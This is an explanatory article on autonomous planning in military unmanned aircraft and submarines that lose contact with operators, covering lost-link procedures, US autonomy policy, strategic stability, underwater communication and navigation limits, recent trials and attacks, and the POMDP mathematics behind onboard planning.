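# Autonomous planning for military unmanned systems in contested environments, and its effect on strategic stability

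## Why a cut-off vehicle must plan for itself, and what strategic stability means

An unmanned vehicle, which some writers prefer to call "uncrewed", is an aircraft, ship, submarine or land vehicle with no crew aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or its own software does. An unmanned submarine travels without a cable and is usually called a UUV or AUV, or an XLUUV if it is one of the largest. Armed forces use unmanned vehicles for reconnaissance, supply, mine-laying, evacuation of the wounded and attack.

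Most of these vehicles depend on a link to an operator, and an opponent can often cut it. One answer is autonomous planning, in which software on the vehicle chooses and revises its course of action towards a set goal without asking an operator. This matters most in a contested environment, where an opponent jams, deceives, hunts or shoots at the vehicle and conditions change during the mission. It also matters for nuclear strategy, because unmanned vehicles could search for nuclear forces, attack them or even deliver nuclear weapons.

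### When the link fails

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is flying to photograph a missile battery on a hostile coast. Halfway there, a jammer drowns out the operator's signal. The aircraft can now stop, return, follow a fixed script or make a new plan.

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, describe the communications link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can sever it. Most vehicles then fall out of the sky or drift off course, unless someone has programmed in a rule for what to do when the link is lost.

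The simplest rule for a vehicle that loses its link is to stop. Dronelink's *What happens if the drone loses connection?*, a support page for consumer drone users, lists three settings: hover in place, return home or land. Hovering is sensible over a park, but over a defended coast it makes the aircraft a stationary target until the battery runs out. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover at all, and a boat that stops its engine is vulnerable to capture.

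An aircraft that returns home when it loses its link may survive, but it abandons the mission. An opponent can then turn back every such aircraft with a jammer and doesn't need a missile. If the aircraft retraces its outward path, the opponent can also guess where to place its guns. The return also depends on the aircraft's estimate of its own position, which usually comes from satellite signals that a jammer can block too.

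With a script, the aircraft flies a list of points loaded before take-off, takes its photographs and returns, even if the command link is jammed. This may be enough for a target that never moves. But a script cannot adjust if the battery has driven off since the morning or a new air-defence unit has set up below the route. An opponent who has watched several flights can also work out the pattern.

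In civil aviation, such predictability is desirable. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), by a student team working with the research organisation MITRE, proposed standardising lost-link procedures. It argued that manufacturers and operators all used different ones, so air traffic controllers could not tell what a cut-off aircraft would do next. In combat, standard procedures would also help an enemy gunner anticipate the aircraft's movements.

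Two essays in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) discuss this conflict. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency calls it a paradox that a military system has to be predictable to its own operators, yet not so predictable that an enemy can exploit it. Dimitri Scheftelowitsch, a computer scientist at TU Dortmund University, sees at least a partial conflict between safety and the need to defeat an adversary, and wants policymakers to settle it in doctrine before engineers build the system.

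The remaining option is for the aircraft to make a new plan. It might approach from the sea, fly low behind a ridge, or skip its second target to save fuel. The opponent can no longer be sure how the aircraft will respond to jamming, but the operator is also less able to predict what it will do. A route that avoids radar well may cross a border or pass close to a site the operator would have kept away from, and nobody can call the aircraft back.

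### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, uses the term "remotely operated platform" for a craft under the active control of an operator who is not on board.

The line between automation and autonomy is harder to draw, and specialists dispute it. Boulanin reports one distinction from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. An automated system follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation, so anyone who has the rules can predict the output. An autonomous system can "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal. By this definition, the return-home setting and the script are both automation. Other specialists see autonomy as just a more complex form of automation. One flight can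 combine human control, automation and autonomy, as when an operator handles the take-off, an autopilot holds the course, and planning software finds a way round the jammer.

Scheftelowitsch describes an autonomous system as one that observes its environment, plans a sequence of actions from those observations and a model of the world, and executes the sequence with little or no human involvement. Designers or operators have to write the plan's goal as a function that a machine can process. The function takes the software's estimate of the current state of the world and returns either a yes or no (has the aircraft photographed the battery?) or a number (how good is this state, given fuel left and time spent within radar range?). The software pursues exactly that goal, so a neighbouring country's border does not affect the choice of route unless someone has written into the function that the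 aircraft must stay out of that country's airspace.

Planning is one of several distinct functions on board a vehicle. Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. Planning selects what to do next. Steering moves the rudder or the throttle to keep the vehicle on plan. Armed vehicles also require a decision to use force against a particular target. An opponent can attack each of these functions separately. For example, false satellite signals can corrupt perception, causing even a flawless planner to compute a route from the wrong starting point.

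### Planning a route and deciding to attack

A vehicle can plan its own route and still need a human to approve an attack. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 regulates the selection and engagement of targets. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so an unmanned submarine that carries only sensors falls outside it, even if the submarine plots its own course for weeks.

The effect of a severed communications link depends on the type of human control, which writers commonly classify by the person's place in a decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates "human in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can halt it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives "human out of the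 loop" as another name for full autonomy, in which the weapon needs no further intervention once activated.

| Human role | Pentagon category | Who selects the target | Effect of a severed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Operator | The weapon may continue against a target already selected, but cannot take a new one |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Software, under an operator's eye | The operator can no longer intervene |
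| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Software | None |

Supervision needs a working link, so jamming turns a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one unless its designers make it hold fire when the link fails. The Pentagon partly guards against this by requiring a weapon to break off or obtain further operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

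A vehicle's ability to plan can vary independently of its authority to attack without human approval. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate in groups. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each engagement. Design and operating procedure impose this limit, since the drone could carry out the whole mission by itself. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, although homing on a radar signal takes far less planning than finding a way through a changing air defence.

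The separation is less clear when targets move. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether drones that then plan a search for individual tanks nearby are carrying out the commander's decision or making a new one. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", but the department has not explained how narrowly an operator must define the group.

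American policy on lost links has also shifted. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be unable, after losing communications, to select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text omits that sentence, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits such a weapon to the operator's targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the United States does not ban weapons that select and engage targets on their own, and their expected advantage is that they could operate where communications are poor or absent. The Pentagon does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a human can meet that requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously (Congressional Research Service,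 2026).

In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No revised text is publicly known, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use, with some caution. Bondar and Mande want the update to cover both the vehicles and the software that assigns targets to many of them at once.

### Strategic stability

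Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals see little gain in striking first or in racing to build more arms. Boulanin adopts a definition based on confidence, in which each country trusts that its adversaries could not undermine its nuclear deterrent by any means, nuclear or otherwise. The *Introduction* to a 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies emphasizes incentives, so that stability exists when rivals deter each other and have no rational reason to escalate to nuclear use. If stability depends on confidence, a new vehicle that does not work very well could still upset it, provided that a rival believes it works.

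Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns pressure to attack quickly during a confrontation. For example, a government that expects to lose its missiles in an attack has a reason to fire them first. Arms-race stability concerns pressure to respond to a rival's deployments with new deployments, as when one state builds missile defences and the other builds more missiles to get through them.

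Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the losses and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. For example, a state can place mines and anti-ship missiles along its coast so that an invader expects a landing to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, whether or not the attack succeeds, as when a state promises to bomb the invader's ports.

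Nuclear deterrence relies heavily on the threat of punishment, which deters little if a first strike can eliminate the means of carrying it out. A second-strike force is therefore important. It consists of nuclear weapons that a state expects to survive an attack and be usable in retaliation, such as missiles on trucks that keep moving through a forest.

Ballistic missile submarines, or SSBNs, are the core of such a force for several states. They are crewed and usually nuclear-powered, and they carry long-range nuclear missiles. An attacker can locate silos and airfields years in advance and aim at them, but a submerged submarine in a large patrol area is very hard to find because seawater blocks radar and light within a short distance. An attacker who destroyed every weapon on land would still face the missiles at sea. The roundtable's *Introduction* counts these submarines, with mobile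 missiles, among the most survivable retaliatory forces. A government that has them can wait to learn whether a warning is false, because its ability to retaliate does not depend on firing at once. However, each submarine carries many warheads, so losing one, or fearing its loss, matters far more than losing a single silo.

Wars can also escalate without anyone choosing to escalate them. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, distinguishes two ways this happens. Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody intended, such as a malfunction. For example, an unmanned boat's steering might jam, causing it to ram a destroyer, whose crew then opens fire on nearby ships. Inadvertent escalation results from an intended act that crossed a line the actor did not see. A navy might send an unmanned submarine to watch surface ships in waters where the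 rival happens to hide its missile submarines, and the rival might think the vehicle is hunting them. Autonomous planning makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. If software chose the vehicle's route after departure, nobody intended it to enter those waters, even though the navy intended to send it.

### Claims about autonomy and stability

Four contributors to Boulanin's collection, along with Sacks and the *Introduction*, set out ways in which autonomy could weaken stability:

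- Swarms of long-range autonomous vehicles, combined with AI-enabled surveillance, could put even mobile missiles and ballistic missile submarines at some additional risk, according to the *Introduction*.
- States that fear for their nuclear forces might respond by planning to launch on warning of an attack, or by giving field commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, as the *Introduction* also suggests.
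- Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy holds that a mere belief in an adversary's ability to defeat retaliation might be enough to provoke destabilising steps.
- Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute expects unmanned combat aircraft to threaten the air defences around critical national assets, which could press a state with no adequate conventional defence towards nuclear use.
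- Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania warns that AI systems tend to fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and so could cause accidental or inadvertent escalation.
- Frank Sauer of Bundeswehr University Munich fears that opposing autonomous systems could set off unwanted escalation within a split second.
- Governments may find it politically easier to start escalatory operations when fewer of their own people are at risk, Sacks argues.

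Other claims, some of them by the same writers, point towards greater stability:

- An autonomous blockade that works predictably, and that the defender has clearly announced, could act as a tripwire whose consequences both sides understand, in Sacks's account.
- Sacks also allows that an attacker may hold back because nobody can say with confidence what an autonomous weapon will do.
- Bondar and Mande of CSIS treat unmanned systems in large numbers, and the autonomy that lets them fight together, as the two components that now define deterrence.
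- Horowitz thinks that AI could in some cases make nuclear operations safer by giving decision makers better information and more time.
- Precise long-range conventional weapons, according to the *Introduction*, give leaders ways to respond in a crisis without crossing the nuclear threshold.

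## Unmanned submarines: what the sea demands and what the vehicles have done

An unmanned submarine loses its radio link when it dives, whereas an opponent has to jam an unmanned aircraft to cut it off. Seawater absorbs radio waves, including satellite positioning signals, and limits how far a camera can see. A submerged vehicle therefore spends most of its mission in conditions that would count as an emergency for an aircraft. It also runs on a battery, so travelling faster reduces how far it can go.

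### Communication under water

Seawater conducts electricity because it contains salt, so it weakens radio waves that pass through it, and the loss grows with frequency. Signals from satellite navigation systems such as GPS, transmitted at around 1.5 gigahertz, fade within centimetres of the surface. In *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, Furgolle (2026) reports that radio between 3 and 30 kilohertz reaches a few tens of metres down, and that frequencies between 3 and 300 hertz also pass through water. The antennas for these frequencies are between several kilometres and several thousand kilometres long. In principle, a large station ashore could send a submerged vehicle a short order, but the vehicle could not reply the same way.

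To exchange messages by ordinary radio, the vehicle has to bring an antenna to or near the surface on a mast, a towed cable or a buoy. Furgolle finds none of these particularly suitable for small vehicles. Anything that breaks the surface can also reveal the vehicle's position.

Sound travels much further through water than radio does, but at about 1,500 metres per second it is some 200,000 times slower. A vehicle's report of a contact takes 20 seconds to reach a ship 30 kilometres away, and the reply takes at least another 20. The link also carries little data. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte sonar image would take more than two hours to send. Differences in temperature, pressure and salinity also bend the sound. Any enemy hydrophone within range can pick up the signal, so a vehicle that needs to stay hidden has good reason to avoid transmitting.

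Because of these limits, modern vehicles interpret sonar data on board. They classify and locate objects with their own processors, Furgolle explains, and then send the result as a short text message. An operator who approves an attack based on such a message has not seen the data behind it. The human is still in the loop, but the vehicle's software has already classified the object, which is the most important judgement.

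A navy can use relays to communicate with its vehicles over longer distances. Furgolle describes seabed hydrophones connected to the coast by optical fibre, which China appears to use in parts of its "Underwater Great Wall", a surveillance network for the South China Sea. Vehicles can also pass a message from one to another until it reaches a ship. Such networks are difficult to build even in home waters, and more so farther away.

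The delay matters most when orders change. Suppose a vehicle comes up once a day to collect its orders, and its government agrees to a ceasefire an hour after it dives. For the next 23 hours the vehicle operates under its wartime orders. More frequent contact would shorten the delay but give the opponent more chances to find the vehicle. The delay may be harmless if the vehicle is unarmed, but if it is armed, the commander has to decide before departure what it is allowed to do if it receives no message.

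### Position error

Without satellite navigation, a submerged vehicle estimates its position by dead reckoning. An inertial navigation system measures the vehicle's accelerations and turns and adds them up from the last known position, so errors accumulate too. A heading error of one degree puts the vehicle about 1.7 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres. A half-knot current that the software has not allowed for carries it 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) in a day.

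Several methods reduce navigation error. Doppler sonar measures the vehicle's speed over the seabed from the change in pitch of an echo, but it works only when the seabed is within range, and it makes noise. Acoustic transponders at known points on the seabed let the vehicle triangulate its position, but someone must lay them beforehand. A vehicle can also surface for a satellite fix, but it risks being detected or receiving a false signal.

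Terrain-aided navigation compares the depths the vehicle measures with a stored map of the seabed. It needs no outside help during the mission, but it needs a good map. Furgolle points out that maps of depths and currents are sensitive military data, which states do not necessarily share, so a navy's survey work may determine where it can send autonomous vehicles. According to Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), China is carrying out huge mapping surveys in the western Pacific. The maps are also useful for science and seabed mining, so the surveys alone do not prove a military purpose.

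The planning software therefore has to track the possible error in its estimated position and decide when a position fix is worth the time and the risk of detection. An error of two kilometres may not matter in the open ocean, but it does near a minefield or the edge of another state's territorial waters. A vehicle could enter those waters while its log shows it safely outside, and the rival state would have no way to tell whether the intrusion was ordered or caused by a navigation error.

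### Speed against range

Most unmanned submarines run on batteries, although Russia's Poseidon is nuclear-powered. According to Furgolle, diesel engines and reactors are too bulky for small vehicles or raise safety problems, and lithium-ion batteries are still not quite reliable enough for military use. The US Navy began a project on hydrogen fuel cells for unmanned submarines in 2023, and other researchers are working on underwater charging stations. For now, the vehicles generally cruise at 5 to 10 knots to save energy.

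Water resistance explains why they go so slowly. The power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power. The vehicle also needs power for its sensors and computers, however fast it moves. If *H* is the power for the electronics, *k* a constant that depends on the hull, *v* the speed and *E* the energy in the battery, then

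range = *E* × *v* / (*H* + *kv*³).

Take an imaginary vehicle with a battery of 100 kilowatt-hours and electronics that draw 500 watts:

| Speed (knots) | Motor (watts) | Electronics (watts) | Endurance (hours) | Range (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 63 | 500 | 178 | 444 |
| 4 | 256 | 500 | 132 | 529 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 500 | 22 | 222 |

Range is greatest when the motor draws half as much power as the electronics, which for this vehicle happens at about 4 knots. Below that speed, the electronics drain the battery before the vehicle has gone very far, and above it, range falls because the motor uses more energy per mile to overcome water resistance.

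Planning also reduces range. If better sensors and larger computers raised the electronics' power draw to 1,000 watts, the range at 5 knots would fall from 500 to 333 nautical miles. Jones similarly notes that, for real vehicles, crossing the Atlantic or the Pacific takes a great deal of space, energy and computing power.

The energy limit also shapes tactics. A vehicle that cruises at 5 knots cannot follow a warship at 20, so it has to predict where the ship will go and wait there. If it sprints to catch a target, it may not have enough energy left to get home. The onboard software has to decide whether to sprint, because only it has the current battery reading.

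### What "autonomous" means under water

Furgolle sets out a rough scale of autonomy. A vehicle that a person steers through a cable is at the bottom. An underwater glider following a pre-planned mission is in the middle; it changes its buoyancy to rise and sink, and turns that motion into forward travel. A vehicle at the top would carry out complex missions as well as a human crew could, and would work with other autonomous vehicles.

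Current vehicles can change their route in response to what they measure, avoid obstacles and navigate by the shape of the seabed. Yet Furgolle finds that they remain "largely pre-programmed" and react within limits set in advance. They are particularly weak at recognising objects, because the technology lags behind its equivalents on land and in the air.

The label "autonomous" is therefore poor evidence of what a vehicle can do. Furgolle notes that many so-called autonomous underwater vehicles are not fully autonomous. The UK government (2025) described its work on autonomy as concerning vehicles that can operate remotely and without direct human input, which does not separate remote control from autonomy.

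### Excalibur's torpedo

The Plymouth company MSubs built Britain's experimental uncrewed submarine, XV Excalibur, which is 12 metres long and two metres across and displaces 19 tonnes, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). The Royal Navy took it over in December 2025, Barton reported in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*.

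In July 2025, operators in Australia remotely controlled Excalibur while it was submerged in British waters, more than 10,000 miles from their control centre. The Royal Navy (2025) presented this as a test of communication and of its ability to work interchangeably with Australia. A signal can cover nearly all of that distance by satellite or cable, and only the last stretch has to pass through water. The Royal Navy did not give the depth or data rate, so the test provides little evidence about whether operators could control a deep vehicle that an enemy is hunting.

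On 13 September 2026 Excalibur fired an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo, an anti-ship and anti-submarine weapon, at a test range in Scotland. The test was part of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which engineers used an exercise torpedo to try to prove the mechanical, electrical and software connections between the weapon and the vehicle. The vehicle carried a specialist management system to fire and control the torpedo, according to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*.

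Some basic details are uncertain. Shephard identifies the torpedo as a Mk 48 Mod 4, whereas *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) repeats a claim that it was a Mod 7. More importantly, neither Allison nor Naval Today reports who or what gave the order to fire. An operator may have sent it, or software may have fired the torpedo at a preset time and place. Either way, the reported aim of the trial did not include finding a ship, identifying it or manoeuvring into a firing position.

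Naval Today reports that the follow-on programme, Project CUTLASS, will deal with command and control and with tactical scenarios, using a different vehicle, the Dive-XL made by the American company Anduril. The British government said the September launch was the first time either Britain or the United States had fired a heavyweight torpedo from an unmanned submarine. Indonesia had already tested a torpedo from its own unmanned submarine, the KSOT, by November 2025, according to a report that Furgolle cites.

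The firing is relevant to deterrence by denial, because a navy might station armed unmanned submarines in a strait so that an opponent expects to lose ships there. But a vehicle waiting there has to distinguish warships from tankers and enemies from neutrals, possibly without being able to consult a human operator. The trial provides no evidence that Excalibur can do this.

### Orca, Ghost Shark and the Chinese vehicles

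The United States has struggled to field a large unmanned submarine. Its best-known project is Boeing's Orca, which Furgolle classes among vehicles of 10 tons or more that need a pier or a specialised ship to launch. O'Connor reports that in July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that repeated setbacks had delayed Orca by around five years. That finding is about Orca's schedule, not how well its planning software works, and O'Connor describes no mission in which Orca revised its own plan.

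Jones calls the American record on large vehicles "stop/start/re-start/stop" and told O'Connor in November 2026 that the country had no major operational programme for them, but that this could change quickly. In March 2026 Anduril had announced that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the US Navy had selected it to produce another extra-large vehicle. The United States does operate a variety of smaller unmanned submarines.

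Australia has moved faster with Anduril's Ghost Shark. Its navy had received a first vehicle by November 2025, and Rafidiarimanda reports that Australia decided to invest up to A$1.7 billion in a fleet. Furgolle sees the fleet as a way to add presence and coverage to a reduced force of crewed submarines, and lists surveillance and anti-submarine warfare as its planned uses. "Extra-large" is a loose term, since Furgolle puts Ghost Shark's weight at 3 tons and classes vehicles as large only from 10 tons. The purchase shows that Australia has confidence in the vehicle, but it remains unclear how much Ghost Shark can decide when it is out of contact, because neither Rafidiarimanda nor Furgolle describes a test of that ability.

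China displayed two extra-large vehicles, the HSU100 and the AJX002, at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Furgolle reports that the AJX002 is around 20 metres long and more than a metre in diameter, and that another Chinese vehicle, revealed in 2023, is over 40 metres long and has torpedo tubes. O'Connor reports that satellite images from 2026 show a large ship under construction in Shanghai, which analysts believe will launch and recover unmanned submarines. Outsiders cannot judge the vehicles' software from a parade, and Jones cautions that they also cannot know whether the vehicles on display are operational or "a form of misdirection".

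Such uncertainty can still affect strategic stability by contributing to an arms race. A rival that sees the AJX002 in a parade may build defences against it before knowing whether it works.

Britain and France are also considering using unmanned vehicles to protect their ballistic missile submarines. France ordered a demonstrator of an unmanned combat submarine in 2024, partly to study whether it could support the country's nuclear-armed submarines, Furgolle reports. Britain's planned Atlantic Bastion network of sensors and vehicles would help its ballistic missile submarines leave port in Scotland safely, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. If these plans succeed, they would strengthen the two countries' second-strike forces. Hunting another state's submarines in the open ocean would demand far more of a vehicle than guarding the approaches to a known port.

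### The attack at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025 Ukraine announced the first attack on a submarine by an unmanned submarine. According to Reuters' *Ukraine says underwater drones hit submarine, but Moscow denies damage* (2025), the target was in the Russian port of Novorossiysk, where Russia had moved many of its Black Sea ships to keep them out of reach. It was a conventionally powered Kilo-class submarine (Project 636.3), which carries Kalibr cruise missiles rather than ballistic missiles. Both governments agree that an attack took place but disagree about its result.

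The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) said its Sub Sea Baby vehicle had critically damaged the submarine and effectively disabled it. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Underwater Drones Blow Up Russian Submarine* places the explosion near the stern, where the propeller, rudders and rear diving planes are. Russia's Black Sea Fleet acknowledged the attack but said it had damaged no ship or submarine, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine carried out by Ukraine* (2025).

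The SBU released a video of a powerful explosion beside a pier, close to a submarine. Reuters confirmed the location as Novorossiysk, according to Marine Technology News' *Ukraine Says Underwater Drones Hit Submarine, Russia Denies Damage* (2025). Plunkett and Barton's *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine* places the submarine just to the left of the detonation in the released images. Commercial satellite images from 16 December show fresh destruction at a corner of the pier near the moored submarine, according to Defense-Aerospace's *New Satellite Images Reveal Damage At Novorossiysk After Ukrainian Underwater Drone Attack* (2025).

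Russia answered with footage of a submarine of the same type at the base. The War Zone's *Aftermath Of Ukraine’s Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* found no clear corroboration for either account at that point. A damaged pier is consistent with either a hit on the stern or a near miss. The Russian footage cannot settle the question either, because a surfaced submarine's propeller and most of its steering gear are under water.

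Later writers tend to treat the Ukrainian account as fact. The National describes a $250,000 drone that severely damaged a $400 million submarine, and O'Connor calls the boat the first casualty of the undersea drone age, but neither presents new evidence of damage. The safest reading is that a large charge exploded close to the submarine and that the extent of the damage is unknown.

It is also not known how much the vehicle decided for itself. When The War Zone published *Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine*, even the method of attack was uncertain, and much about the Sub Sea Baby was unknown. Attacking a moored submarine requires less planning than finding one at sea, because the attacker can study the berth in advance and load a route. Alternatively, an operator could have steered the vehicle by radio if it ran at or near the surface. The attack is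 therefore weak evidence for autonomous planning.

The Novorossiysk attack is stronger evidence about deterrence. Russia had treated the port as relatively safe, and the explosion showed that Ukraine could deliver a charge to within metres of a submarine there, whether or not it crippled the boat. The attack is weaker evidence about Sacks's claim that governments find escalation easier when their own people are not at risk. Ukraine risked no crew inside the harbour, but it was already fighting a full-scale war and had attacked the port before with aerial and sea drones.

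### Is full autonomy still at an early stage?

In January 2026, Furgolle judged the technology for fully autonomous military operations under water to be at an "embryonic stage", because a vehicle needs navigation, energy, detection, communication and mission planning all at once, and these have progressed unevenly. Furgolle writes that underwater autonomy is in practice mostly remote operation or supervision, and that the main military uses are still surveillance and dealing with mines.

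The Excalibur firing came within the year but does not change that view, because Furgolle's study treats weapons as a largely solved part of the problem, since navies can adapt those that crewed vessels already carry. The September trial confirmed this for one vehicle and one torpedo. Orca's delays also fit Furgolle's account, as does Jones's remark in November about the lack of a major American programme.

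There was more progress on networks. Furgolle wrote that militaries did not yet have the wider organisation needed to integrate unmanned submarines. According to Rafidiarimanda, Britain, Australia and the United States held a six-week exercise called Lanternfish in mid-2026, where they worked on joining many different vehicles and sensors into a single surveillance network. This was a step towards the organisation Furgolle had in mind, but the exercise concerned the protection of seabed infrastructure and included remotely piloted vehicles, so it did not test how vehicles operate autonomously against an opponent.

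The strongest claim to the contrary comes from the French shipbuilder Naval Group. The National reports that its Steeris control system lets vehicles react independently to unforeseen events, such as an enemy vessel suddenly appearing, and uses AI to reconfigure the mission. That would be full autonomous planning. But this is the manufacturer's account of a system still in development, and what the newspaper saw was a video of small torpedo-carrying vehicles converging on a submarine at about 50 knots. Aymeric Moullart De Torcy, the company's military director of unmanned systems, said in the same article that there were many drones for survey but not for combat. He also expects such vehicles to deter crewed submarines, because commanders would not want to risk their sailors against a machine, but no navy has yet tested this.

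On the public evidence, Furgolle's judgement held through 2026, though secret programmes could be further ahead. The judgement also depends on measuring full autonomy against the performance of a human crew, which is a demanding standard. A vehicle that falls far short of it can still blow up a pier next to a submarine. Furgolle excludes torpedoes from the study, but acknowledges that one-way attack vehicles blur the boundary. Furgolle also finds that on-board tactical decisions are improving in narrow, specialised systems, and gives France's F21 torpedo as an example.

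Furgolle thinks further progress will depend on whether agentic AI, software that pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing, fulfils its promise in an opaque and complex environment. Better software could fairly quickly improve how a vehicle recognises objects and revises plans, but it cannot make sound travel faster, and any extra power it uses reduces the vehicle's range.

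## How planning software works when an opponent is trying to defeat it

Planning software repeatedly estimates the situation from sensor readings, predicts the result of each available option, chooses an action, and carries it out, revising the estimate when new readings arrive. The same cycle can guide a research vehicle through ocean currents or an armed drone through air defences. Unlike the currents, the air defences are run by a commander who will move the guns after learning how the drone usually flies.

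The software can revise a vehicle's tasks as well as its route. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes an underwater vehicle that must visit several points in turn. At each point, its software compares the time taken with the schedule. If the vehicle is late, the software plans a new route, reorders the remaining tasks or changes their priorities. On a less autonomous vehicle, an operator would decide which point to skip.

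### From sensor readings to a decision

In the earlier example, an unmanned aircraft is flying to photograph a missile battery when jamming cuts it off from its operator. The battery is in one of two valleys and may move to the other during the flight. The aircraft's sensor detects the battery's radar, but it sometimes misses a signal or gives a false alarm.

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the software cannot measure the true state of the world directly and has to work with probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on anything earlier. The process has six parts:

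| Part | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States | *S* | The battery is in the northern valley or the southern one |
| Actions | *A* | Fly north, fly south, or wait and listen |
| Transition probabilities | *T* | The chance that the battery changes valley |
| Rewards | *R* | A large gain for a photograph, small losses for fuel and time |
| Observations | Ω | A radar signal, or silence |
| Observation probabilities | *O* | The chance of a signal, given where the battery is |

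*Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same six parts for an unmanned surface vessel that must avoid collisions and obey traffic rules. The state covers the motion of the vessel and every ship around it.

The software's estimate of the situation is a belief, written *b*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, the software computes a new belief *b*′:

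*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum over all the old states *s* gives the predicted probability that the world is now in state *s*′, before the software takes the new reading into account. The factor *O* then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the reading fits *s*′. The symbol ∝ means that the software finally scales the results to add up to one.

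Suppose the software initially assigns a 70% probability to the battery being in the north, and there is a 20% chance that the battery changes valley in the next hour. The predicted probability that it is in the north after that hour is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. The aircraft then listens towards the northern valley. If the battery is there, the sensor picks up its radar 60% of the time, and if it is not, the sensor gives a false alarm 10% of the time. This time the sensor detects nothing. The probability of that is 0.4 if the battery is in the north and 0.9 if it is in the south, so the two weights are 0.62 × 0.4 = 0.248 and 0.38 × 0.9 = 0.342. Dividing each weight by their sum gives updated probabilities of 42% for the north and 58% for the south.

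If the aircraft has fuel to visit only one valley, it should now fly south, with a 58% chance of finding the battery. If it listens once more with the same sensor before choosing, and the battery stays where it is, the chance rises to about 77%. A planner that works with beliefs can therefore justify spending time and fuel solely to gather information. Many practical systems do not plan this way. *AquaBEV-Nav* (2026), which describes an underwater navigation system tested in simulated reefs and a pool, leaves making the planner account for uncertainty in its predictions to future work.

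### Why nobody computes the perfect plan

An exact solution to a POMDP gives the best action for every possible belief. Finding one is easy with two valleys. But if a hostile ship could be in any cell of a 100-by-100 map, there are 10,000 states, and with two ships there are 100 million. Looking ahead also requires a lot of computation. With five actions and ten possible observations, each step multiplies the number of possible futures by 50, so ten steps produce nearly 10¹⁷ of them. No computer on a small vehicle can examine them all, so engineers use approximations.

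One approximation is to examine a random sample of possible futures. Darvariu, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders*, tested this with gliders in the North Sea. A glider dives for three or four hours, surfaces, gets a satellite fix and has five to ten minutes to exchange data. The software uses those minutes to choose the direction of the next dive. Because the fix shows where the glider is, the software treats the present state as known and only the end point of each dive as uncertain.

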